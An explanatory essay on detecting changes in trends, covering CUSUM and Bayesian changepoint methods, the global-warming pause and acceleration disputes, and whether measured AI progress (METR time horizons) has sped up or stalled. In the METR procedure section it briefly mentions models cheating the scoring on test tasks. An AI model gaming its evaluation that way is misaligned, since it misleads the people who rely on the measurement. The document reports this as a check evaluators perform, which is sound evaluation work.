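The CUSUM needs about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the single-point rule needs about 44. With quarterly figures, that means waiting two and a half years or eleven years. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. The single-point rule is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, and Xie and colleagues note that it is the best possible rule for catching a change the moment it occurs. Many analysts therefore run both, though this produces more false alarms than using either alone.

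Individual waits vary widely around these averages. A single-point rule that averages 370 observations between false alarms has a 24% chance of giving one within the first 100.

The limit h sets the trade between the two errors. SAS, a statistics software company, publishes run lengths for many designs, including these with k = 0.5:

| h | Observations between false alarms | The same, with quarterly data | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | The same, with quarterly data |
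|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 15 years | 6.4 | 19 months |
| 4 | 168 | 42 years | 8.4 | 25 months |
| 5 | 465 | 116 years | 10.4 | 31 months |
| 6 | 1,277 | 319 years | 12.4 | 37 months |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds only two observations to the delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the general result behind this. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

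log(observations between false alarms) / (d²/2)

where d is the shift in standard deviations. Caution is therefore fairly cheap, while small changes are expensive to detect, since halving the shift quadruples the delay. They also report a proof that, for independent data with known distributions before and after the change, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM.

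In practice the old mean and standard deviation are estimates. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* considers estimates based on 25 samples of four or five measurements each. Even with that much data, the estimated standard deviation is more than 10% too low about one time in ten. An estimate that is 10% too low cuts the single-point rule's average interval between false alarms from 370 observations to 144.

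A trend needs to be removed from a series before monitoring, because the CUSUM is designed to detect a change in a steady level. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) does this by fitting a line to the historical data and subtracting it. Monitoring the change from one figure to the next is an alternative, but it discards evidence. If the library's yearly growth rises by 4 thousand visitors, each yearly change is 4 thousand higher than before, while the distance from the old line grows to 4, 8 and then 12 thousand. Using yearly changes also increases the standard deviation of the noise by 41%.

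The library's count of 32 thousand in year nine was 2.73 standard errors above the forecast, which brings the sum to 2.23. A count of 38 thousand in year ten would raise the sum to 6.8 and set off the alarm. A count of 34 thousand, as expected after a level shift, would raise it only to 4.3, and the alarm would come in year eleven if the shift lasted. A count of 30 thousand would lower it to 1.7. The published run lengths don't apply here because eight counts give only a rough estimate of the line, and any error in that estimate carries over into every later forecast.

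### A running probability

A decision-maker can't read the probability of a change from a CUSUM of 4.35, but an analyst can calculate it from the same figures by supplying a base rate. In the textbook series, y − 0.5 is the logarithm of how many times more likely a figure y is after a rise of one standard deviation than before it. The analyst can therefore use Bayes' rule to update the odds at each observation, after adding the chance that the change has only just happened.

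With a base rate of 3% per observation, the probability of a change reaches 37% at observation 4, then falls to 13% at the next. After the real change, it rises to 43%, 77%, 93% and, at observation 11, 96%. With a base rate of 0.5%, it doesn't pass 95% until observation 13. A sixfold disagreement about the base rate would greatly affect the interpretation of a single figure, but here it delays passing 95% by only two observations.

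Albert Shiryaev showed in the 1960s that, when the base rate is constant, the best rule is to raise an alarm once the probability that the trend has already turned passes a fixed threshold. According to Halme and Koivunen, a threshold of 95% keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. This holds only if the assumed base rate and size of change are right.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a more general method that allows repeated changes and doesn't need to know the new level in advance. It tracks the "run length", the number of observations since the last change, and keeps a probability for every possible value. (This is a different quantity from the average run length of an alarm rule.) When a new figure arrives, the method proceeds as follows:

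1. For each possible run length, predict the new figure using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to the figure that arrived.
3. Move a fixed share of each result to "a new run starts here", and let the rest continue as a run that is one observation longer. The share is the base rate, which Adams and MacKay call the hazard.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

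They tried it on measurements from a borehole, daily returns on American shares from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. For the first two they set the hazard at 1 in 250. In the borehole data, the run length dropped to zero where the level changed abruptly. For a trending series, the prediction in the first step has to come from a line rather than a constant level.

The useful output is the probability that the current run is short, say three observations or fewer. The probability that a new run starts at the latest observation is easy to misread. With a constant hazard, it always equals the hazard, whatever the latest figure was, because the new run doesn't contain any data yet.

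The standard version also mistakes outliers for changes. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, ran it on the Dow Jones share index for the day of the 2013 "Twitter flash crash", when a false report briefly sent prices down, and it detected three changes. Their own version gives less weight to extreme values and correctly detected none. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) gives conditions under which a single outlier can never make a change more likely than not. An analyst who adopts those settings cannot call a turn from one data point, and so will detect a real turn at least one observation late.

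### Why a new slope takes longer to establish

An alarm shows that the series has left its old path. To say that growth has sped up or slowed down, the analyst also needs an estimate of the new slope. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the average of m figures has a variance of σ²/m. The textbook chapter *Trends* gives the variance of a slope fitted to m equally spaced figures:

12σ² / [m(m² − 1)]

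For quarterly releases, the standard errors, in units of σ, are:

| Figures since the break | Months from first to last | Error of the new level | Error of the new slope, per quarter | Error of the new slope, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Two quarterly figures give almost no information about annual growth. If the analyst wants the estimated change to be at least twice its standard error, detecting a level shift of one σ takes four figures, spanning nine months. Detecting a change in slope that adds one σ a year takes ten figures, spanning 27 months, because each release adds only 0.25σ.

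If the true change is two standard errors, however, the estimate has only an even chance of being significant. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) uses 3.3 standard errors, which raises the chance to 90%. The level shift then takes 11 figures (30 months) to detect and the slope change 13 (36 months). The gap narrows because doubling the number of figures cuts the slope's standard error by nearly two thirds, but an average's by less than a third.

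For the library, counts of 32 thousand and 38 thousand would imply new growth of 6 thousand a year, with a standard error of 1.6 thousand. This is 2.4 standard errors above the old growth of 2 thousand a year, just short of the 2.45 needed with eight past counts. So even if the year-ten count exactly matched what a take-off predicts, it would not be enough to show that the slope had changed.

All these waits are minimums, since they assume a known break date and independent noise. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend of 5% a decade in monthly data with a standard deviation of 10% takes 16.3 years if the noise is independent, and 23.4 years if neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5. A sudden level shift during the record, such as one caused by a change of instrument, can lengthen the wait by half or more.

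In a more extreme example, *Trends* fits a line to 60 points of a simulated random walk, which has no trend because each value equals the last one plus noise. The fitted slope is 15.8 standard errors from zero.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The person responsible for a decision often can't wait 27 months, and doesn't have to. Let p be the probability that the trend has turned, C₁ the cost of acting when it hasn't (a false alarm), and C₂ the cost of failing to act when it has (a missed turn). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and not acting has an expected cost of pC₂. Acting is therefore cheaper when pC₂ is greater than (1 − p)C₁, which rearranges to

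p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If missing a turn does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, action is justified once the chance of a turn reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Saying that the trend has turned would still be unjustified at 10%, because nine out of ten such statements would be false.

Doctors use the same rule, and they also use a patient's threshold for acting to infer how the patient weighs the two possible mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. People who can't say how much worse it would be to miss a turn than to prepare unnecessarily can often say at what probability they would start to prepare, and the ratio of the two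 harms can be calculated from that probability.

Different actions have different thresholds. Suppose the library's council would waste 10,000 pounds on architect's plans if visits fell back, but lose 90,000 by having no plans ready if they kept rising. The threshold for ordering plans is then 10%. If building the new reading room would waste 900,000 pounds should visits fall back, and not building it would cost 100,000 should they keep rising, the threshold for building is 90%. The probability of a continued rise, estimated from the pooled library records, is 26%, so under the rule the council would order the plans but not build.

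But the rule compares acting now with never acting, and the council can also wait a year. If next year's count were certain to show whether the trend had turned, waiting would cost only the damage from a year's delay, D, and only if the trend had turned. D would then replace C₂ in the rule. If D is 10,000 pounds, the threshold for ordering plans rises from 10% to 50%, and the council should wait. If D is 40,000 pounds, the threshold is 20%, and the council should order them. Since the next count may well be ambiguous, the true threshold lies between those given by the two versions of the rule. The case for waiting is stronger when delay costs little and the next figure is likely to be informative, even if missing a turn would eventually be very expensive.

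Public announcements need a higher threshold than private precautions. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled weather warnings whose users stop complying after too many false alarms, and found that a forecaster can do more good by warning only at a probability above the one the cost rule gives. A council can quietly order plans when the chance of a turn is 26%, but a newspaper that announced a turn at that probability would be wrong about three times in four, and readers would learn to ignore it.

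### Wording a provisional call

A provisional call should give the baseline, the size of the departure from it, the probability and the result that would change the author's mind. It should also distinguish a lasting rise from faster growth, because evidence of a lasting rise is usually available sooner. The following versions for the library assume counts of 32,000, 36,000 and 42,000 in years nine, ten and eleven.

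After year nine, the evidence is weak, and because 32 thousand was only just past the limit, a range is more honest than the 26%:

> "Visits reached 32,000 this year, 4,000 above the trend of the previous eight years. The difference may be due to chance or a temporary effect. We put the probability of a lasting change at 10% to 25%. A count near 30,000 next year would put visits back on the old trend, while 34,000 or more would make a lasting change more likely."

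After year ten, the evidence is moderate. Two extreme figures in a row raise a 3% base rate to about 80%, provided that no temporary cause affected both:

> "Visits have been well above the old trend for two years. We think there is about an 80% chance that the change will last, but we cannot yet tell a one-time rise from faster growth. Next year, a count near 37,000 would suggest a one-time rise, and a count near 42,000 would suggest faster growth. A count near 32,000 would mean visits had returned to the old trend, and we would withdraw this assessment."

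After year eleven, the evidence is strong enough to say that the trend has turned:

> "Since about year nine, visits have grown by roughly 5,000 a year, compared with 2,000 before. We are more than 95% confident that the change is lasting. If the faster growth continues, next year's count should be near 47,000. If the count is 41,000 or less, we would withdraw the claim of faster growth and describe the change as a one-time rise."

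## A long test case: the claimed slowdown and acceleration of global warming

Since the 1970s, the Earth's average surface temperature has risen by a little under 0.2°C per decade. Single years typically lie about 0.1°C above or below that trend, a gap equal to about five years of warming. Since about 2009, researchers have claimed to see both a slowdown and an acceleration in this noisy record, and both claims have led to unusually well-documented disputes.

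### How the start year helped to make a pause

The year 1998 was exceptionally warm because of a strong El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for some months. From about 2009, climate researchers began to write that warming had paused since 1998. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 peer-reviewed articles up to 2016 that referred to a "pause" or "hiatus" in the title or abstract. In the 90 that gave dates and a dataset, the start year ranged from 1995 to 2004, usually with little or no statistical justification. In most early papers the terms meant that warming had stopped, but in later ones they often meant only that it had slowed.

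A line fitted to temperatures from 1998 onward starts high because 1998 was a hot year. In HadCRUT, the main British temperature record, such a line was nearly flat in the versions available from 2008 to 2012. But the line for the earlier decades ends well below the start of the new one, so drawing both implies that the temperature jumped in 1998 and then barely changed. When Risbey and colleagues made the two lines meet, the later slope was at least 0.1°C per decade in every dataset and every version available at the time.

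The ocean data were also biased. Buoys had replaced ships as a source of sea temperatures, and because buoys give slightly lower readings, the oceans seemed to warm more slowly than they did. A new version of HadCRUT partly corrected this in 2012, and its trend since 1998 rose by about 0.05°C per decade. The two American records, from NASA and the weather and ocean agency NOAA, followed in 2015. Between 2012 and 2015, all three records agreed on a low trend only by coincidence. HadCRUT had too few readings from the fast-warming Arctic, and the American records still contained the ocean bias.

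The NOAA team that published the 2015 correction concluded that there had been no slowdown. But the choice between separate and joined trend lines mattered more than the correction. With separate lines, an analyst needed up to 17 years of NASA's data, old or corrected, to establish that the temperature was rising at all, while 12 years were enough with joined lines.

### Searching for a slope change

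In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015) estimated the dates of trend changes from the data. They fitted connected straight lines to four temperature records, assuming beforehand that a slope change was equally likely in any year, and chose the number of changes with a score that penalises complexity. For every record, the best fit had three changes, around 1912, 1940 and 1970. When they tried to add a fourth, the estimates didn't converge.

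Failing to find a change means little if the test couldn't have detected one, so Cahill and colleagues simulated 100 versions of NASA's record in which warming stopped in 1998. Their method detected a change after 1998 in 92 of them. They simulated only a complete stop, and a slowdown to half the old rate would have been harder to detect.

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) showed how much the choice of period matters. In the HadCRUT record, the world warmed by 0.17°C per decade from 1972 to 2000 but by only 0.03°C per decade from 2001 to 2014. With yearly noise of 0.103°C, a slope fitted to 14 years has a standard error of 0.068°C per decade, so the later trend is 2.1 standard errors below the earlier one. For a 14-year period picked at random, the chance of a trend this low is under 2%.

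But people had picked these years because warming was slow in them. Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 series from 1972 to 2014 with a constant underlying warming trend, and 31% contained at least one 14-year stretch as slow as the real one. With NASA's data, the share was 73%. For 2000 to 2012, another popular choice, it was 96% with NASA's data, so a stretch that slow was very likely to appear even if the underlying trend hadn't changed.

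### Two claims about the same years

Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real. They agreed that warming had not stopped and that the statistical tests used to argue against a slowdown were sound. But the surface had warmed more slowly than in previous decades while greenhouse gases kept accumulating. They attributed this mainly to a slow oscillation in the Pacific, which had entered its cool phase, and partly to volcanic eruptions. In ten of 262 climate-model runs, the Pacific happened to be in the same phase, and those ten runs reproduced the slow warming.

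They also objected to the NOAA team's baseline of 1950 to 1999. That period includes a plateau that lasted into the 1970s, which lowers the average warming rate and makes later warming look normal. They found that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2001.

The two sides were partly testing different claims, which can both be true. The searches for a slope change tested whether the long-term trend had altered. Fyfe and colleagues described a one-off deviation of about a decade, and suggested that warming might "surge" back when the Pacific changed phase. The two sides did disagree about whether the slowdown was statistically significant. The critics have the better case here, because the comparison with 1972 to 2001 makes no allowance for choosing a slow period after seeing the data. But Fyfe and colleagues were right that the fluctuations have physical causes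 worth studying, and research on those causes later became important for detecting acceleration.

The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record in most datasets. *Young People's Burden* (2016), a study of the emission cuts needed to limit warming, concluded that this was enough to remove "the illusion of a hiatus". Some people then suspected an acceleration, but Rahmstorf and colleagues found neither a slowdown nor an acceleration since the 1970s in data up to 2016. The next prediction was also wrong. In January 2018 the climate scientist James Hansen thought it plausible, if not likely, that the next ten years would give the impression of another hiatus, according to a reader's comment on the blog RealClimate (2018).

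### The acceleration that was "not detectable yet"

The years 2023 and 2024 were the hottest on record. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) used data up to 2023. They fitted the trend in four datasets up to 2022 and forecast the temperature for 2023. In all four, the actual temperature was above the 95% prediction interval, a clear departure from the trend.

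They then searched for changes in slope, allowing for the unknown date of any change and for the correlation between neighbouring years, and found none after the 1970s. When they ignored the correlation, they found an acceleration in HadCRUT in 2012, which they present as an example of a false result. They also chose not to use a more sensitive test that looks only for faster warming, because the idea of an acceleration had come from the same observations.

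The most useful part of the study is its calculation of how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

| Start of faster warming | Last year of data | Smallest detectable increase in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2024 | 67% |
| 2008 | 2024 | 75% |
| 2010 | 2024 | 84% |
| 2015 | 2024 | 133% |
| 2010 | 2030 | 58% |
| 2010 | 2040 | 39% |

In HadCRUT, the largest apparent change began in 2013, when the rate rose 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29°C per decade. For the change to be statistically significant by 2023, the rate would have had to double. The test could therefore have missed an acceleration of great practical importance.

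Beaulieu and colleagues said this plainly, but summaries of such results tend to sound more certain. UC Santa Cruz (2024) announced that the study confirmed the planet was warming "at a statistically steady rate", which sounds like evidence that nothing had changed. A 2017 Potsdam Institute press release quoted Rahmstorf as saying that global warming was "not slowing down or speeding up", but the underlying paper left open the possibility that an acceleration had begun around 2014. Nine years later, Rahmstorf reported an acceleration starting around that date.

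### Removing known causes of noise

Grant Foster told Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* that climate scientists already agreed the rate was higher than before, but "we couldn't prove that statistically". Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, published in March 2026, tried to do so by removing part of the noise. They modelled temperature as

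temperature = trend + a × volcanic dust + b × El Niño + c × sunspots + remaining noise

Independent measurements exist for all three influences, and each affects the temperature after a lag of some months. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the raw temperatures as a first guess at the trend, and subtract it.
2. Estimate how much of the remainder follows each of the three influences, and with what lag.
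3. Subtract these effects from the raw temperatures to get an adjusted series.
4. Draw a new curve through the adjusted series and repeat.

After four repetitions, the adjustments changed by less than 0.01°C. Foster and Rahmstorf then applied the same kind of slope-change test that Beaulieu and colleagues used.

| Temperatures | Data up to | Significant slope change since the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
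| Raw | 2023 | None of four datasets |
| Raw | 2024 | None of five datasets |
| Adjusted | 2022 | Two of five datasets, at the 95% level |
| Adjusted | 2024 | All five datasets, at the 99% level |

The new result came from adjusting the data, although in three of the five datasets it also depended on including the two hottest years. Adding 2024 to the raw data wasn't enough, and the null hypothesis, a constant rate of warming since the 1970s, was the same throughout. In all five datasets, the estimated change in rate came between February 2013 and February 2014, and the rate since then is 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade.

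The formula for the error of a slope shows why less noise shortens the detection delay. Suppose that warming speeds up by 0.16°C per decade at a known date, the old rate is also known, and the yearly noise is 0.1°C. The estimated change reaches twice its standard error after 13 years, or after 8 years if an adjustment halves the noise. Beaulieu and colleagues had expected that including El Niño would allow earlier detection. They calculated that a 75% increase in the warming rate takes about 16 years to detect in the raw data, so a change of that size in 2013 would have become visible only around 2029.

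### Objections to the new verdict

An adjustment is an estimate, and its errors can look like a trend. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the significance tests leave out the adjustment's uncertainty. This omission matters most for 2023 and 2024. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on those years, and any warmth left over would be mistaken for acceleration.

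Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, agrees that warming has probably accelerated but warns about testing nearly the same data again with a more complex model, because researchers could try different lags, trend forms and noise models until a combination shows acceleration. But Foster and Rahmstorf had published most of their adjustment method in 2011, when it showed no acceleration, so they didn't design it to produce this result.

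*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) reports the most demanding check, a walk-forward test. Vera-Valdés tested for a rising rate of warming at the end of every month from 1990 to 2025, using a model that included El Niño and solar activity. That makes 432 tests per dataset, so Vera-Valdés also calculated stricter limits that keep the chance of any false alarm across the 432 tests to 5%.

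| Dataset | Significant from, on a single test | First significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 (European) | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | Not by the end of 2025 |

The correction delays detection by six to seven and a half years, and two of the five datasets never pass. If the model leaves out El Niño and solar activity, none of the five pass. The correction is necessary for someone who checks the series every month and announces the first alarm. It isn't needed for a single test, on the full record, of whether warming had accelerated by the end of 2025, and all five datasets pass that test.

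Vera-Valdés also proves that, given enough data, a test for a sudden change will find one even if the rate has risen gradually. So the date of 2013 or 2014 doesn't necessarily mean that anything sudden happened then.

Evidence from outside the temperature record supports an acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf cite estimates that the human influence on the Earth's energy balance grew 50% faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, mainly because cleaner air contained fewer particles that reflect sunlight. In 2024, one expert pointed out to the Science Media Centre that satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less from year to year, already showed the Earth's heating rate increasing. Climate models also show some acceleration. In the runs that Lenssen examined, average warming rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, though the individual runs overlap widely. Because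 there is a known cause that would speed up warming, the base rate for a break is higher than the history of the series alone suggests, and the acceleration is more credible than the corrected tests alone imply.

### How fast the planet is warming now

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. In *The kinematics of global warming*, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026) applied four methods to the same five datasets, with data up to early 2026. In their preferred model, which lets the acceleration vary over time, the average acceleration since 2015 is significant in all five datasets.

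| Method | Warming so far | Current rate per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola since 1970 | 1.36°C | 0.28°C |
| Two straight lines since 1970 | 1.42°C | 0.36°C |
| Preferred flexible model | 1.41°C | 0.47°C |
| Local curve | 1.45°C | 0.54°C |

The methods nearly agree on the level, but the highest estimate of the rate is almost twice the lowest. A parabola forces the rate to change steadily over more than fifty years, so it can't show a recent burst. The flexible methods can, but they depend more on the last few years, which include 2023 and 2024.

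The difference affects when warming would reach the Paris climate agreement's limit of 1.5°C. *Young People's Burden* estimated about 2040, at a steady 0.18°C per decade. If the faster rate that Foster and Rahmstorf found since 2013–14 continues, the trend line would cross the limit between 2026 and 2029, depending on the dataset.

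## Calls that AI progress has sped up or stalled

The temperature record covers more than a century, but climate researchers still needed about ten years of data to confirm that warming had sped up. The most widely cited record of AI progress begins with models from 2019. It comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Progress is measured here by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons at a 50% success rate for OpenAI models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Steady exponential growth like this is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and METR states its slope as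 a doubling time.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
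2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which is usually several times less.

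The curve is shallow, so a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was first measured at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a steepness, b, of about 0.58. If the model's true success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes were 60% instead of 50%, with the same steepness, its 50% horizon would double to 9.6 hours.

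Also, only 14 of the original 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, so few could show where a strong model starts to fail. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and recording how much the horizon moves, so the intervals show how much the result might change with a new set of tasks. All models take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score, and a comparison between two models is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Similarly, if METR had overestimated every human time by the same percentage, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right.

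*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, the public data could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

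### What the January 2026 re-estimate changed

In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and changed the software that runs the tests. For seven models, the announcement lists both estimates, in minutes:

| Model | First estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
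| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. The average absolute revision was 30%.

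These revisions are large compared with the progress from one model to the next. At the growth rate METR now estimates, the correction to GPT-5's estimate equals almost three months of progress, and the correction to the later GPT-4 version's equals more than five months in the other direction. Leading models often appear two to four months apart, so a claim that the newest one is above or below the trend can depend entirely on a figure that METR will later change.

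The trend became steeper because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), which raises yearly growth in the time horizon from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new doubling time is inside the old interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same.

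Part of the change comes from a change in how the trend was measured. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though that calculation reused the old scores for the three oldest models. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

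### A speed-up call that began with six models

METR's first results, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. They also suggested faster growth since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only about six models.

Six models were too few to show that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. Suppose that models typically lie half a doubling above or below the trend, and that six of them came out at even intervals over a year. The slope then has a standard error of 0.6 doublings a year. A seven-month doubling time is 1.7 doublings a year and a four-month one is 3.0, so the difference is 2.2 standard errors. With six points, the difference would have to be 2.8 standard errors to be significant, even if the old slope were known exactly. With twelve models at the same spacing, it would be about 6 standard errors.

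In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The post judged progress to be somewhat faster than before, but not much. The January 2026 re-estimate lowered METR's doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

Epoch AI made the most careful test, in April 2026. Besides METR's horizon, it used its own index of general capability, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

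- one straight line,
- a line with at most one bend,
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest,
- five curves that steepen to different degrees.

Reasoning models, such as o1, work through a problem in written steps before they answer.

Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them, with the same kind of walk-forward check in which the straight line did best for the library. It decided in advance to score the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months, and then checked whether leaving out any single model would have changed which curve did best. It also repeated the test with all the main numbered releases, in case the result depended on using only record-setting models.

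A single straight line did clearly worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models showed a shift in level and a change in slope, with growth two to three times as fast as for other models. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish the new rate or whether growth is still accelerating. The three measures also aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

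On WeirdML, the single straight line did best, so progress there may never have sped up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The test also had little power to detect a change, because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar change in a separate series. It first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. That raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. When two further models came out, the institute declined to say whether they marked a new trend, which was sensible with only two new points.

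### Two calls of a stall

In November 2024, news reports said that the largest new models had improved on their predecessors less than the companies had hoped, and many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. METR's later figures show the time horizon doubling about every three months from 2024 onward.

The reports were mainly about one method, training ever larger models on ever more text. Progress on the tests came largely from other changes. Epoch AI links it to several that happened within a few months of each other, including more computing power spent on each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. The claim about the older method may therefore have been right, but it did not hold for AI progress as a whole.

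The second call followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap, and ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by then. METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. That was disappointing only compared with the expected leap, since the seven-month doubling trend, measured from o3's release almost four months earlier, predicted 2 hours 20 minutes.

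The re-estimate shortened the time horizon's doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 from 204 days to 137, so these two models no longer support even the claim that growth was ordinary.

Some people drew a narrower conclusion from GPT-5, and it held. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, posted the score along with the 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Someone replied that the 25 minutes was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario's curve, which grew faster than exponentially, reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025. In December, Opus 4.5 set a new record at 50% success, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A single score was enough here because the rival forecast was specific and far from the measured value, requiring a nearly tenfold increase in under five months.

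METR distrusts curves that level off because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Until growth has begun to slow, the data give almost no information about where it will stop.

### When models outgrow the test

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Lee, this result contributed greatly to the impression that progress was accelerating further.

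From the revised estimate for Opus 4.5, the trend since 2019 predicts 7.0 hours for a model released two and a half months later, the trend since 2023 predicts 7.9, and the trend since 2024 predicts 9.6. All three predictions are inside the interval, so the score fits all three trends and isn't evidence of a fourth, faster one. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

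But the model had clearly improved. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That left too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve well. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

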